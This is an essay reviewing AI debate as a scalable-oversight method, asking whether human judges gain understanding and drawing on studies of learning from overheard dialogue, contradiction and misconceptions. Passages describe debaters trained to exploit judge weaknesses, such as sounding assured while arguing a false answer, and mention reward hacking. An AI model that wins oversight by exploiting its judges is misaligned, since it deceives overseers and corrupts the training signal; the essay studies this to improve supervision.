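# What human judges learn from watching two AI systems argue

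## The debate procedure and what a judge could gain from it

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have since tried it with students or language models as debaters, and with hundreds of members of the public as judges. Most have measured how often the judge picks the correct answer. This doesn't show whether the judge also comes to understand the question, because a judge could get better at picking answers without understanding any more than before. A debate could also make the judge more confident without improving either accuracy or understanding.

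### Why people need help to supervise AI

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues point out that a person can show a system how to label a photograph, but can only judge whether a robot has done a backflip, not demonstrate it. In harder tasks, a person cannot judge even the finished answer, because its flaws are too subtle to spot. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of computer code that human judges can read without being able to tell how it will run.

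Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Debate adds a second system of equal ability and rewards it for finding the flaw that the person would miss.

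### How a debate runs

Both systems see the question, and each takes an answer. In the 2018 design, they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign the answers, one correct and one incorrect, so that the experimenters know which side is wrong. The systems then take turns arguing, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One system answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if the Alaska side has no answer to that, Bali wins. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without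 going through the merits of the two places. The judge may therefore choose the right destination after learning how long an expedited passport takes and almost nothing new about either place.

Debate formats vary. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, with up to 150 words per argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used six-turn debates about a detective story. Each side laid out the scene, accused a suspect and then rebutted the other's accusation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges wrote comments and questions between rounds and decided when to end the debate.

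The verdict then becomes a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in a variant where one side offers a solution and the other criticises it. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A human judge's stated confidence can also set the rewards. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a scheme where a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one. Over many debates, training strengthens whatever habits won. A consistent weakness in the judge therefore does harm beyond the wrong verdicts it causes, because the debaters learn to exploit it. Experiments with human judges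 generally don't use the verdicts for training, so they test the quality of the signal but not the effect of training on it.

### The central assumption

Debate depends on the claim that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Each debater gains what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose any falsehood the other relies on. If exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should lead debaters to adopt it. A formal argument from complexity theory supports this idea for ideal debaters and a judge who reliably checks the last step, but Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test on people.

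Within months, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses debate among other methods, questioned whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. Liu and colleagues state the most important condition for a human judge, which is that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

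Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned this into a programme of experiments. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. They thought a judge would reach answers beyond their own ability if they could follow arguments they could not have invented. But a judge who welcomed flattering evidence would reward debaters for supplying more of it. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to be worth testing, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and judges. They wanted questions whose answers the experimenters knew and the judge did not, with a plausible false answer and at least some facts that the judge could check. Most later experiments follow this outline.

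### What to compare a debate with

If judges pick the correct answer 75% of the time after a debate, that figure means little unless we know how often they would have picked it without the debate. The simplest comparison is a no-help baseline, in which the judge sees only the question and the two possible answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this direct question-answering. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked the same judges for an answer before and after the debate, which shows reversals in both directions. A net gain of 15 correct judges might consist of 15 corrections, or of 25 corrections and 10 judges who switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

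Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the only available adviser is sometimes actively misleading.

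Consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will score exactly 50%, which is worse than a judge who knew enough to score 60% without help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. If debate beats consultancy, that shows that having an opponent protects the judge from a misleading adviser. Debate must also beat the no-help baseline to show that the advice helped the judge.

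### Four things a judge could take away

Nearly every study measures the judge's gain by verdict accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Accuracy can rise without the judge learning anything. In an experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was a small image-recognition network that identified handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The network was fixed throughout, so its improvement came from better evidence. People can gain in the same way. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur at the board game Go can estimate which of two professionals is stronger by watching who wins, without understanding why the moves were good.

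Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a judge says "80%" on fifty questions, about forty of those verdicts should be correct. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability on each answer and scored them by a logarithmic rule,

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Leaving the length penalty aside, 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15 and 90% on the wrong one −3.32. Bluffing does not pay under this rule. A judge whose true chance of being right is 70% can expect −0.88 by saying 70% and −1.35 by saying 95%. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Both rules reward accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score alone does not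 prove that the judge's confidence was well placed. Nor is calibration worth much by itself: someone who answers "50%" to every two-answer question in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated and of no use as a supervisor.

Judges show that they understand a subject when they can correctly answer new questions that the debate did not answer, which is called transfer. An experimenter can measure transfer by asking judges such a question after the debate and comparing their answers with those of people who saw no debate. Few debate experiments include such a question. Carro and colleagues come closest. Some of their judges read a debate about United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Irving and Askell, and later Bowman, also ask whether skill at judging debates in one field carries over to another. This is a different sense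 of transfer, because a person might get better at judging arguments in general without learning any chemistry from a debate about chemistry.

Felt understanding is the judge's own rating of how well they understand the matter, for instance on a scale from one to seven. It differs from confidence in the verdict, since a patient may be sure that a doctor is right and know that they could not explain why. It also differs from tested understanding, and an experimenter can measure the gap between the two only by collecting both. Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on will rest on a case where the human "fully understood why that answer is correct", and wants judges to decide with high confidence only when they have fully satisfactory reasons. But a judge following that instruction can rely only on their own sense of being satisfied, so the safeguard works only as well as felt understanding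 tracks actual understanding.

### An invented example

Suppose two groups of 100 judges watch a debate about whether a glass of water, full to the brim with an ice cube floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts. One debater correctly argues that it will not, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the meltwater fills exactly that space. The other argues that it will, because the part of the ice above the surface has to go somewhere. In each group, 60 judges have the right answer before the debate and 75 have it afterwards.

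In the tone group, 40 judges adopt the answer of whichever speaker sounds more assured, who here is the honest one. Of these 40, 25 were already right and 15 were wrong, so the whole gain comes from those 15. The other 60 keep their original answers, 35 right and 25 wrong. The numbers are the same in the reason group, but there the 40 judges adopt the honest answer because they followed the point about displaced water. Suppose everyone in both groups reports 75% confidence and rates their understanding at six out of seven. The two groups then have identical verdict accuracy, calibration and felt understanding.

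The judges then answer a new question without hearing a debate. The glass is again full to the brim, but the ice sits on a stone above the water. This time the glass overflows when the ice melts, because the ice was not displacing any water. The example assumes that this question is as hard as the first for someone who has seen no debate, and that judges with no reason to favor either answer split as they did before. The last row of the table gives the result of another debate on floating ice, with new judges of the same two kinds, in which the lying debater sounds more confident.

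| Correct answers out of 100 | Tone group | Reason group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 60 | 60 |
| After a debate in which the assured speaker is right | 75 | 75 |
| New question, no speakers | 60 | 75 |
| Debate in which the assured speaker is wrong | 35 | 75 |

Judges who relied on tone do no better on the new question than if they had never seen a debate, and when the assured speaker is wrong they do much worse than with no help. Swapping the tone would expose these judges' reliance on it, but judges who relied on a different cue, such as the length of the argument, would pass that check without having understood anything. The transfer question tests whether judges understood the reason. Remembering the old verdict must not help them answer it, so the new question puts the ice on a stone.

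Training on the two groups' verdicts would also produce very different results. If each judge casts one vote and a debater's reward is its share of the votes, the honest debater receives 0.75 from either group in the original debate. When the liar sounds assured instead, the liar receives 0.65 from the tone group and 0.25 from the reason group. A system trained on the tone group's verdicts would learn to sound assured, whichever side it argued.

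### The judge as an overhearer

Education researchers have long studied a similar position under the name vicarious learning. Lee (2010), in *Vicarious Learning from Tutorial Dialogue*, defines it as learning from watching others learn; in a wider sense it covers learning from other people's talk or actions without taking part. An overhearer follows a conversation that is not addressed to them and cannot interrupt it. A judge reading a finished debate is in much the same position, and cannot tell the speakers when a word is unclear or a step goes by too fast.

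Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who was present but took little part in the exchange misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to other judges.

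Judging a debate is only partly like overhearing a tutoring session. Debaters write to persuade the judge, whereas a tutor and pupil talk to each other, and in an assigned debate one side argues for something false. Judges who can question the debaters, as in the study by Michael and colleagues, are hardly overhearers. Still, researchers on vicarious learning commonly test what observers can do after the conversation ends, which debate experiments seldom do.

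## Experiments on people who overhear teaching conversations

Someone who overhears a conversation usually understands less of it than the person the speaker is addressing, even though both hear the same words. Schober and Clark showed this in 1989 with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. One student described a series of figures so that a partner could put a matching set in the same order, while other students listened in and tried to do the same. The partners were more accurate than the overhearers. According to Chen's *Learning by Watching Tutorial Videos* (2022), 20 students took part in the conversations and 40 overheard them.

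*Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) lists the advantages that Schober and Clark saw in taking part in a conversation. Partners can work out a description together, check that each has understood the other, and settle on a way of seeing the figure that suits them both. Overhearers get descriptions suited to someone else, and the speaker moves on once the partner has found the figure, even if the overhearer is still looking. Schober and Clark let some overhearers stop and restart the tape as often as they liked, but this did not help them. Judges who read a debate transcript at their own speed have much the same freedom, so if the result also holds for arguments, rereading will not make up for being unable to ask questions.

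### When a conversation serves overhearers better than a monologue

In a 1999 study with 167 students, Fox Tree found that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately after dialogues than after monologues. Speakers had described the figures either to a partner who could talk freely or to one who could only follow instructions. Monologues might have been expected to work better, since speakers who know that nobody can ask for clarification may describe things more fully and in better order. Fox Tree used only recordings in which the partner had ordered the figures correctly, so the overhearers never heard a conversation that had ended in a misunderstanding.

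Fox Tree suggested two explanations. A dialogue often contains two descriptions of the same figure, so a listener who cannot see it as a chicken may see it as an ice skater. Speakers in dialogue also use more small words such as "well", "oh" and "I mean", which may help a listener follow where the conversation is going.

Catchpole repeated the experiment with 72 students and added two variations. Each student heard 12 descriptions and picked each figure from 20 on a screen, so guessing would succeed about one time in 20. For the first variation, Catchpole cut the partner's voice from some of the recorded dialogues. For the second, some students heard a speaker's first description of each figure, while others heard only the second or the eighth, by which time the speaker and partner had agreed on a kind of shorthand.

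| Share of figures identified | Monologue | Dialogue without the partner's voice | Full dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Second description | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Eighth description | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hearing two perspectives cannot fully explain the advantage of dialogue. By the eighth description, speakers in dialogue used about seven words, compared with about 18 in monologue, and a description might be reduced to a single term such as "chicken". Newcomers still identified more figures from these short descriptions than from the longer monologues. By then the partners were saying only about one word per figure, so the overhearers must have gained from something in the speakers' own words. The partners' earlier replies may have led the speakers to better descriptions. The results for the first descriptions are harder to interpret, because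 accuracy without the partner's voice fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

An older experiment with richer material supports the same conclusion. Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) had people watch a film and describe the plot to a listener, who was allowed to respond freely, in single words or not at all. The more the listener responded, the better overhearers retold the plot. Catchpole notes a flaw, however. The experimenters did not tell the speaker when they cut off the listener's replies, so the speaker may have misread the silence.

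These results support the arrangement that Irving and Askell tried in their informal debates, where one judge asked questions and other judges read the transcript. A reader can benefit from someone else's questions, partly because the questions improve what the speakers say. But picking out a figure shows only that the listener knows what the speaker is referring to. Education researchers have used recorded and simulated lessons to study whether overhearers learn a subject.

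### Which questions help an overhearer

For *Overhearing Dialogues and Monologues in Virtual Tutoring Sessions* (2000), Craig, Gholson and colleagues recruited 48 psychology students at the University of Memphis who rated their knowledge of computers as average or lower. Each student watched two animated agents with synthetic voices, a tutor and a pupil, go through eight subtopics in computing. Half the students heard about hardware and half about software.

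The tutor opened each subtopic with a short introduction. In the monologue condition, the tutee then asked one question and the tutor presented the rest of the material without a break. In the dialogue condition, the tutee asked five to 14 questions on each subtopic, 66 in all, and the tutor presented the material as answers. The tutor's words were identical in both conditions. In the lesson on operating systems, for example, the tutee in the dialogue asked what "booting up" meant, why a computer needs an operating system and what would happen without one. The tutor replied to the last question that the user would have to enter everything as zeros and ones.

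Afterwards, the students wrote answers to two open questions about what they had heard. They then switched topics, so those who had heard about hardware now turned to software. This time the tutor appeared alone and gave only the short introductions, and the students could ask the experimenter as many questions as they liked. They then took a second written test on the new topic. Craig and colleagues scored both tests by counting the propositions, or separate statements, that each student wrote.

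| Average number of propositions written | Dialogue | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the overheard topic | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| Test on the second topic, after the student's own questions | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| Both tests together | 46.2 | 36.3 |

The differences in the combined score and in the score on the second topic are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20. The difference on the overheard topic is not significant. Only this score measures what students learned directly from the lesson they overheard, so it is still unclear whether the dialogue taught them more.

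The students' own questions better explain the gap on the second topic. Those who had overheard the dialogue took an average of 29.7 turns questioning the experimenter, compared with 19.0 for the monologue group. Half of the dialogue group's questions were about causes, consequences, purposes or mechanisms, compared with 36% of the monologue group's. The monologue group more often asked yes-or-no questions or just said they did not understand. Craig and colleagues suggest that the dialogue group's better questions may have produced their better scores. The students seem to have learned this way of asking questions from the tutee. A judge could use that skill only in a debate that allowed the judge to ask questions.

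The scoring also has the weakness that it measures how much students wrote rather than how much they got right. In *Vicarious learning*, Driscoll, Craig and colleagues (2003) counted relevant content separately and also varied what the tutee said. Every student heard four computing topics as dialogue and four as monologue. In the first experiment, with 48 students, the dialogues contained a series of deep questions (why, how or what would happen if). Students wrote more in total, and more relevant content, about the dialogue topics. In the second experiment, with 96 students, the tutee asked deep questions, asked shallow questions or only made comments, and in a fourth version the tutor spoke the comments. Students did better with dialogue than with monologue only when the tutee asked deep questions.

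An exchange between two speakers may not be necessary either. In 2006, Craig, Sullins and colleagues taught computing to 140 undergraduates and put the same deep questions into both a dialogue and a monologue. Chen reports that the two groups gained equally. Both gained more than students who overheard a dialogue without deep questions, and more than students who worked with the computer tutor themselves. Deep questions may help because listeners then know what the next statement is meant to explain.

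If judges understood more after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, the improvement might have come from the opposing debater or from a larger number of "why" and "how" questions in the debate transcripts. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to put the same questions to the consultant.

The tutee's questions in these studies were scripted, and scripted questions can be far better than the ones real pupils ask. In *Vicarious learning from dialogue and discourse* (1999), Cox, McKendree and colleagues instead used recordings of a real student learning from a tutor how to parse a sentence and draw its structure as a tree diagram. According to Chen, the 54 undergraduates in this study gained as much from a monologue as from the recorded dialogue.

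### Watching in pairs

A second research group, led by Michelene Chi at Arizona State University, used unscripted lessons and changed what the observers did while watching. In a study of 70 undergraduates, Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) filmed a tutor with 30 years of teaching experience helping students solve physics problems. Other students watched the films, alone or in pairs, while solving the same problems. Further groups studied without a film, also alone or in pairs. Students who watched in pairs learned as much as the students in the films, but those who watched alone learned less.

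Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014) then compared dialogue with monologue. *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) describes the method in detail. The subject was diffusion, the process by which dye spreads through water. Each dye molecule moves at random and the spread is the combined effect of these movements, but students tend to imagine the dye flowing like a stream. Five tutors, only one of them with much experience, each taught two undergraduates on film. They also explained the material twice without a pupil, using the same diagrams and simulations. The dialogues averaged 25 minutes and the monologues 21.

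Forty undergraduates watched the videos in pairs, with ten pairs for each kind. All first read a two-page text and took a test. Each pair then filled in one shared workbook, with 22 questions on seven situations, and could pause or rewind the video. Afterwards, every student took a final test alone. Eighteen of its 29 questions covered situations like those in the workbook, and the other 11 were transfer questions about unfamiliar ones.

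On the transfer questions, dialogue watchers improved by about one standard deviation (d = 1.08). An analysis that adjusted for earlier scores found no difference between them and the ten students whom the tutors had taught directly. Monologue watchers showed no significant gain (d = 0.36, p = 0.26). In a direct comparison, dialogue watchers did better than monologue watchers (t(38) = 2.05, p < 0.05), where t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For two groups of 20, this t value corresponds to a difference of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Chi and colleagues report an effect size of 0.07, which does not fit the t value.

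Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the best evidence that observers can come to understand something, because its questions presented situations that the workbook had not covered. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison treats the 40 students as independent cases, although they worked in 20 pairs and partners discussed every question with each other. Even when they are counted this way, the result only narrowly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

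### How a tutee sets observers to work

Chi and colleagues explain the result with a framework called ICAP, which sorts the ways people engage with learning material into four kinds: interactive, constructive, active and passive. Passive learners only pay attention. Active learners handle the material without adding to it, for instance by underlining a sentence or copying out a solution. Constructive learners produce something the material did not contain, such as an explanation or a question. Interactive learners do this together, each building on or challenging what the other has said. The framework predicts that learning improves at each step from passive to interactive, at least on tests that require more than recall.

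An earlier experiment supports the idea that a learner's own activity matters more than the teacher's skill. In 2001, Chi and four colleagues forbade tutors to explain or give feedback. The tutors could only offer general prompts such as "What were you thinking there?" Their pupils learned as much as pupils with ordinary tutoring, apparently because the prompts led them to explain things for themselves.

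All the pairs in the diffusion experiment had the same workbook and the same instructions to discuss it, but students who watched dialogues made an average of 45 comments each about diffusion, compared with 28 for those who watched monologues. Dialogue pairs also worked out an average of 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest from the video, while monologue pairs worked out 10.9. Across all 20 pairs, those who made more comments about diffusion also learned more (r = 0.50).

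Chi and colleagues looked for the cause in what the tutees did. Dialogue watchers referred to the tutee's words about nine times per video and to the tutor's about four times, although the tutor was the one who knew the subject. Chi and colleagues suggest that beginners find another beginner's wording easier to follow. The tutees also seem to have served as models. When a tutee asked more questions about a problem, the watching pair tended to ask each other more questions (r = 0.30). Real tutees asked only three questions per video on average, compared with 66 in the scripted lesson by Craig and colleagues.

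Mistakes had a similar effect. Tutees said something incorrect in 27 of the 70 filmed problem discussions, and the tutor responded to the error every time. Pairs of observers made an average of 8.4 comments on the problems with errors and 5.3 on the others. They also commented more just after an error than just before it (3.7 against 2.9). Chi and colleagues think that seeing a tutee struggle makes observers try harder, perhaps because they sympathise or because they realise they can't just copy the answer.

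The difficulty of the problems could also explain the link between tutees' mistakes and observers' discussion, since harder problems would cause more mistakes and give observers more to discuss. Comparing comments before and after an error only partly rules this out, because discussion may increase as a problem goes on.

Chi and colleagues also argue that observers did not learn from the content of the errors and corrections, because the number of errors in a video showed no significant correlation with the observers' gains. The number of deep questions the tutor asked showed no significant correlation either. But with only ten dialogue pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The correlation was 0.31 for errors and 0.33 for the tutor's corrections. Effects of that size could be real, but an experiment this small would probably not detect them.

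If the ICAP account is right, how much judges learn from a debate depends heavily on what they have to do while reading it. A judge who only picks a winner may remain passive, while one who must write down, in their own words, why one side's objection succeeds has to be constructive. Writing comments between rounds, as judges did in the study by Michael and colleagues, may teach them something that reading alone would not. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same debate transcripts and asking only one group for written reasons.

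### Where the advantage disappears

Most judges in debate experiments work alone, so it matters whether dialogue also helps people who watch by themselves. The evidence conflicts. Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, taught diffusion to 65 eighth-grade pupils, who watched either a dialogue or a monologue, alone or in pairs. To allow for different starting points, Muldner and colleagues measured each pupil's gain as a share of the possible improvement:

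adjusted gain = (final score − first score) / (100 − first score),

with scores in percent. A pupil who went from 20 to 60 and one who went from 80 to 90 would both have a gain of 50%.

Pupils who worked in pairs gained 21.0%, and those who worked alone gained 5.5%. Over the whole test, the type of video made no significant difference. Muldner and colleagues then separated nine questions answered explicitly in the lesson from 15 that required inference, most of them set in a new context. One explicit question asked whether a dye molecule that had moved into a second beaker could return to the first, a point the tutor had discussed in the video. One inference question asked why oxygen and carbon dioxide cross a cell's membrane. The correct answer was that the molecules move at random, not that the cell pulls in what it needs.

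On the explicit questions, pupils who had seen the dialogue gained 39.3%, compared with 23.6% for those who had seen the monologue. On the inference questions, the average gain was about 2%, and neither the type of video nor having a partner made a significant difference. The dialogue helped pupils answer questions that it had answered, but did not detectably help them with the inference questions. A debate experiment that measured only verdict accuracy could not have detected this difference, because the debate contains an argument for the correct answer.

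Another unexpected result was that, on the explicit questions, pupils who watched alone gained significantly more from dialogue than from monologue, while the difference for pairs was not significant. Chen found the reverse with 60 junior high school pupils in a rural part of China. Chen recorded two lessons about memory, sleep and diet, one with a 12-year-old boy as the pupil and one without a pupil, and included the same deep questions and misconceptions in both. The dialogue was better than the monologue only for pupils who watched in pairs, and pairs did better than solo watchers only with the dialogue. Almost all of Chen's test questions were about facts stated in the video, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer. The dialogue video was also seven minutes longer than the monologue video.

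Other comparisons are no more consistent. Craig, Chi and VanLehn (2009) taught 67 college students about rotational motion and found that pairs learned more from dialogue than from monologue. Watching in pairs brought no benefit with the monologue, even though the partners discussed the problems. But when Muldner, Lam and Chi repeated their diffusion experiment with 40 junior high school students, all watching in pairs, the dialogue and monologue groups gained about the same. Both gained less than students who had a tutor.

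Age may explain some of this, since the clearest successes on transfer questions come from undergraduates. But the studies also differ in subject, test and video length, and most have fewer than 20 people or pairs in each condition. Experiments this small can easily produce opposite results by chance.

A regular course is a harder test of dialogue videos than a laboratory session. Ding, Adams and colleagues, including Chi, tried the videos in a university course and published the outcome in 2018 as *Failure to Replicate Using Dialogue Videos in Learning*. The same year, Cooper, Ding and colleagues, again including Chi, reported on a physiology course with 280 students. According to Chen's summary, the type of video made no significant difference to quiz scores for students with average or better grades, but students with low grades did better after the monologues. Nearly 60% of the class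 said they preferred videos with only the instructor.

Students in a real course can learn the material elsewhere and may not give a video their full attention, so Cooper and colleagues did not conclude that dialogue is useless. But people who supervise AI systems for a living would work in conditions more like the course than the laboratory. They would also vary in ability, and the result for weaker students suggests that following two speakers may take more effort than some people can manage.

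### How a tutorial differs from a debate

In all the lessons described here, the tutor was trying to tell the truth. Muldner, Lam and Chi required their tutors to score at least 80% on a test about diffusion before filming. Observers could therefore benefit from believing the tutor, and what they remembered the tutor saying was probably correct. In a debate where each side is assigned an answer, a judge who remembers a lot will remember many points in support of the wrong answer. Craig and colleagues scored recall by counting propositions. If an experimenter did the same after a debate, remembering the losing side's falsehoods would raise the judge's score.

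Observers can also rely on the tutor's authority to settle disagreements. When a tutee said that pressure pushes dye molecules across a container, observers knew that the tutee was a beginner and that the tutor was there to correct mistakes. Two debaters have equal standing and each says the other is wrong, so the judge has to work out who is right and may lack the knowledge to do so.

A tutee knows about as little as the observer, and so tends to ask the questions the observer would have asked and get confused in the same places. Debaters know more than the judge and question each other in order to win, so they may not discuss a point that confuses the judge because they both understand it, as in Irving and Askell's debate about computer science. A judge who can interrupt fills part of the tutee's role, and later readers of the transcript may benefit if the same things confuse them.

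Debate should be easier to follow than an overheard lesson in one respect. A tutor adapts explanations to the tutee alone, whereas debaters lose if the judge cannot follow them. Each side therefore has a reason to explain the points that help its case clearly, and its opponent has a reason to explain the points that harm it. Experiments with agents who contradict each other can show whether observers learn from speakers who disagree, which lessons with a cooperative tutor cannot.

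## Experiments on people who watch speakers disagree or make mistakes

Psychologists have built lessons in which speakers contradict each other or make mistakes, and observers have often learned more from them than from one person's clear explanation. Disagreement might make observers think harder, or it might state a mistake that observers share but haven't noticed. Observers might also learn only because someone they trust eventually gives the right answer. Debate judges never get an answer from someone they trust, so if this last explanation is right, watching a debate might not help them in the same way.

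### Agents that contradict each other

D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, gave people a task much like a debate judge's. Each learner discussed scientific case studies on a computer with two animated agents, a tutor and a fellow student. The agents gave their opinions, and the learner had to decide which opinion had more scientific merit. In the control condition, both agents were right. In two other conditions they disagreed, and either the tutor or the student agent was right. In the fourth, they agreed on a wrong opinion.

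Learners' ratings of their own confusion hardly changed when the agents contradicted each other. Their answers to questions asked right after a contradiction were more informative. D'Mello and colleagues took poor answers at that point as a sign of confusion, because someone who is sure of the material should keep answering correctly when the agents disagree.

Contradictions improved learners' scores on later tests only when they confused the learners. According to a TherapyToronto summary of the research, confused learners scored higher on a difficult test and were better at finding flaws in new case studies. Finding flaws in an unfamiliar study is a form of transfer, so this is evidence that people can come to understand something by hearing others disagree about it.

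This evidence is limited, however, because D'Mello and colleagues could choose who heard a contradiction but not who would be confused by it. Attentive learners are more likely both to notice that the agents disagree and to learn, so attention may explain part of the advantage.

If poor answers are a good sign of confusion, the learners who gained the most were those who struggled to say which agent was right. In a debate experiment, these learners would have been the judges with the worst verdicts. An experimenter who measured only verdict accuracy would have concluded that the contradictions harmed them.

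However, the agents appear to have corrected their false statements before the final tests, so the experiments probably do not show what people learn from a contradiction that nobody resolves. Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the reflection involved in resolving confusion. They expect people to learn little if they lack the motivation, ability or guidance to resolve it. A judge who finishes a debate undecided may be in that position. Their account is less useful for understanding a judge who resolves the confusion by settling on the wrong answer, which is the greater danger when people use the verdict to supervise an AI system.

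Observers can also resolve a contradiction with little thought by siding with the speaker they expect to know more. Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, noted that researchers had paid less attention to the expertise and relative status of the speakers who contradict each other. Trusting the tutor agent works only when the student agent is the one who is wrong. The condition with a mistaken tutor is therefore the closest to a debate in which the lying side sounds more authoritative.

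### A pupil who makes the observer's mistake

Most people start learning physics with ideas about motion, many of them wrong. Muller, Sharma and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptual change through vicarious learning in an authentic physics setting*, tested whether teaching videos should mention such misconceptions. They showed second-year students one of two videos about quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. In one video, a student and a tutor discussed common misconceptions and resolved them. The other was a lecture on the same correct physics. Students who watched the dialogue did better by 0.71 standard deviations.

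Unlike the lecture, the dialogue had a second speaker and discussed misconceptions, so either difference could explain the result. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, separated the two. They randomly assigned first-year students to one of four videos about Newton's first two laws of motion and analysed results from 364 students. All four videos presented the same correct physics with the same examples, including a juggler's ball and a toy car on a ramp. Students answered the same 26 questions before and after watching.

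| Video | Speakers | Discusses misconceptions | Length (min:s) | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 1 | No | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extra material | 1 | No | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Lecture that refutes misconceptions | 1 | Yes | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue between student and tutor | 2 | Yes | 11:22 | 4.77 |

Students learned more from both videos that discussed misconceptions than from the short lecture, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Viewing time cannot explain this, because students learned much less from the lecture with extra material, which was as long as the dialogue. The refuting lecture and the dialogue differed by only 0.36 marks, and chance could easily produce a gap that small given how widely students' gains varied. Hearing a misconception stated and refuted seems to have helped, but there is no clear sign that it mattered whether one person or two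 spoke.

Fox Tree and Mayer came to a similar conclusion in 2008 with the tangram task. They compared recordings that gave one perspective on a figure with recordings that gave several. Hearing several helped overhearers, whether the recording was a dialogue or a monologue. But a second description of a tangram is unlikely to mislead anyone, because both descriptions can fit the figure, whereas in a debate with assigned answers one of the two perspectives is false.

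The physics dialogue contained false statements, and Muller and colleagues did not warn viewers about them. In the part about juggling, the student says that the hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades as the ball rises until it balances gravity at the top. In fact, apart from air resistance, gravity is the only force on the ball once it leaves the hand. The tutor asks questions until the student admits to missing something, while the lecturer in the refutation video calls the idea a misconception and explains that it confuses velocity with force.

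It is harder to tell how much the students understood afterwards. Every video directly answered 12 of the 26 questions, while the other 14 required students to apply the laws to new situations. Muller and colleagues report only the combined gain, and an average gain of less than five marks could have come entirely from those 12 questions. They also excluded 314 of the 678 students, including 116 who never finished the final test and 75 who watched more than one video. If weaker students were more likely to give up during the longer videos, those videos would seem more effective than they were.

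Students with the least background in physics gained significantly more from the videos that discussed misconceptions than from the short lecture. But the median final score for this group across all four videos was 23%, or about six questions out of 26. An explanation can be much better than the alternative and still leave most of its audience unable to answer most of the questions. This matters for debate because the least knowledgeable judges need the most help.

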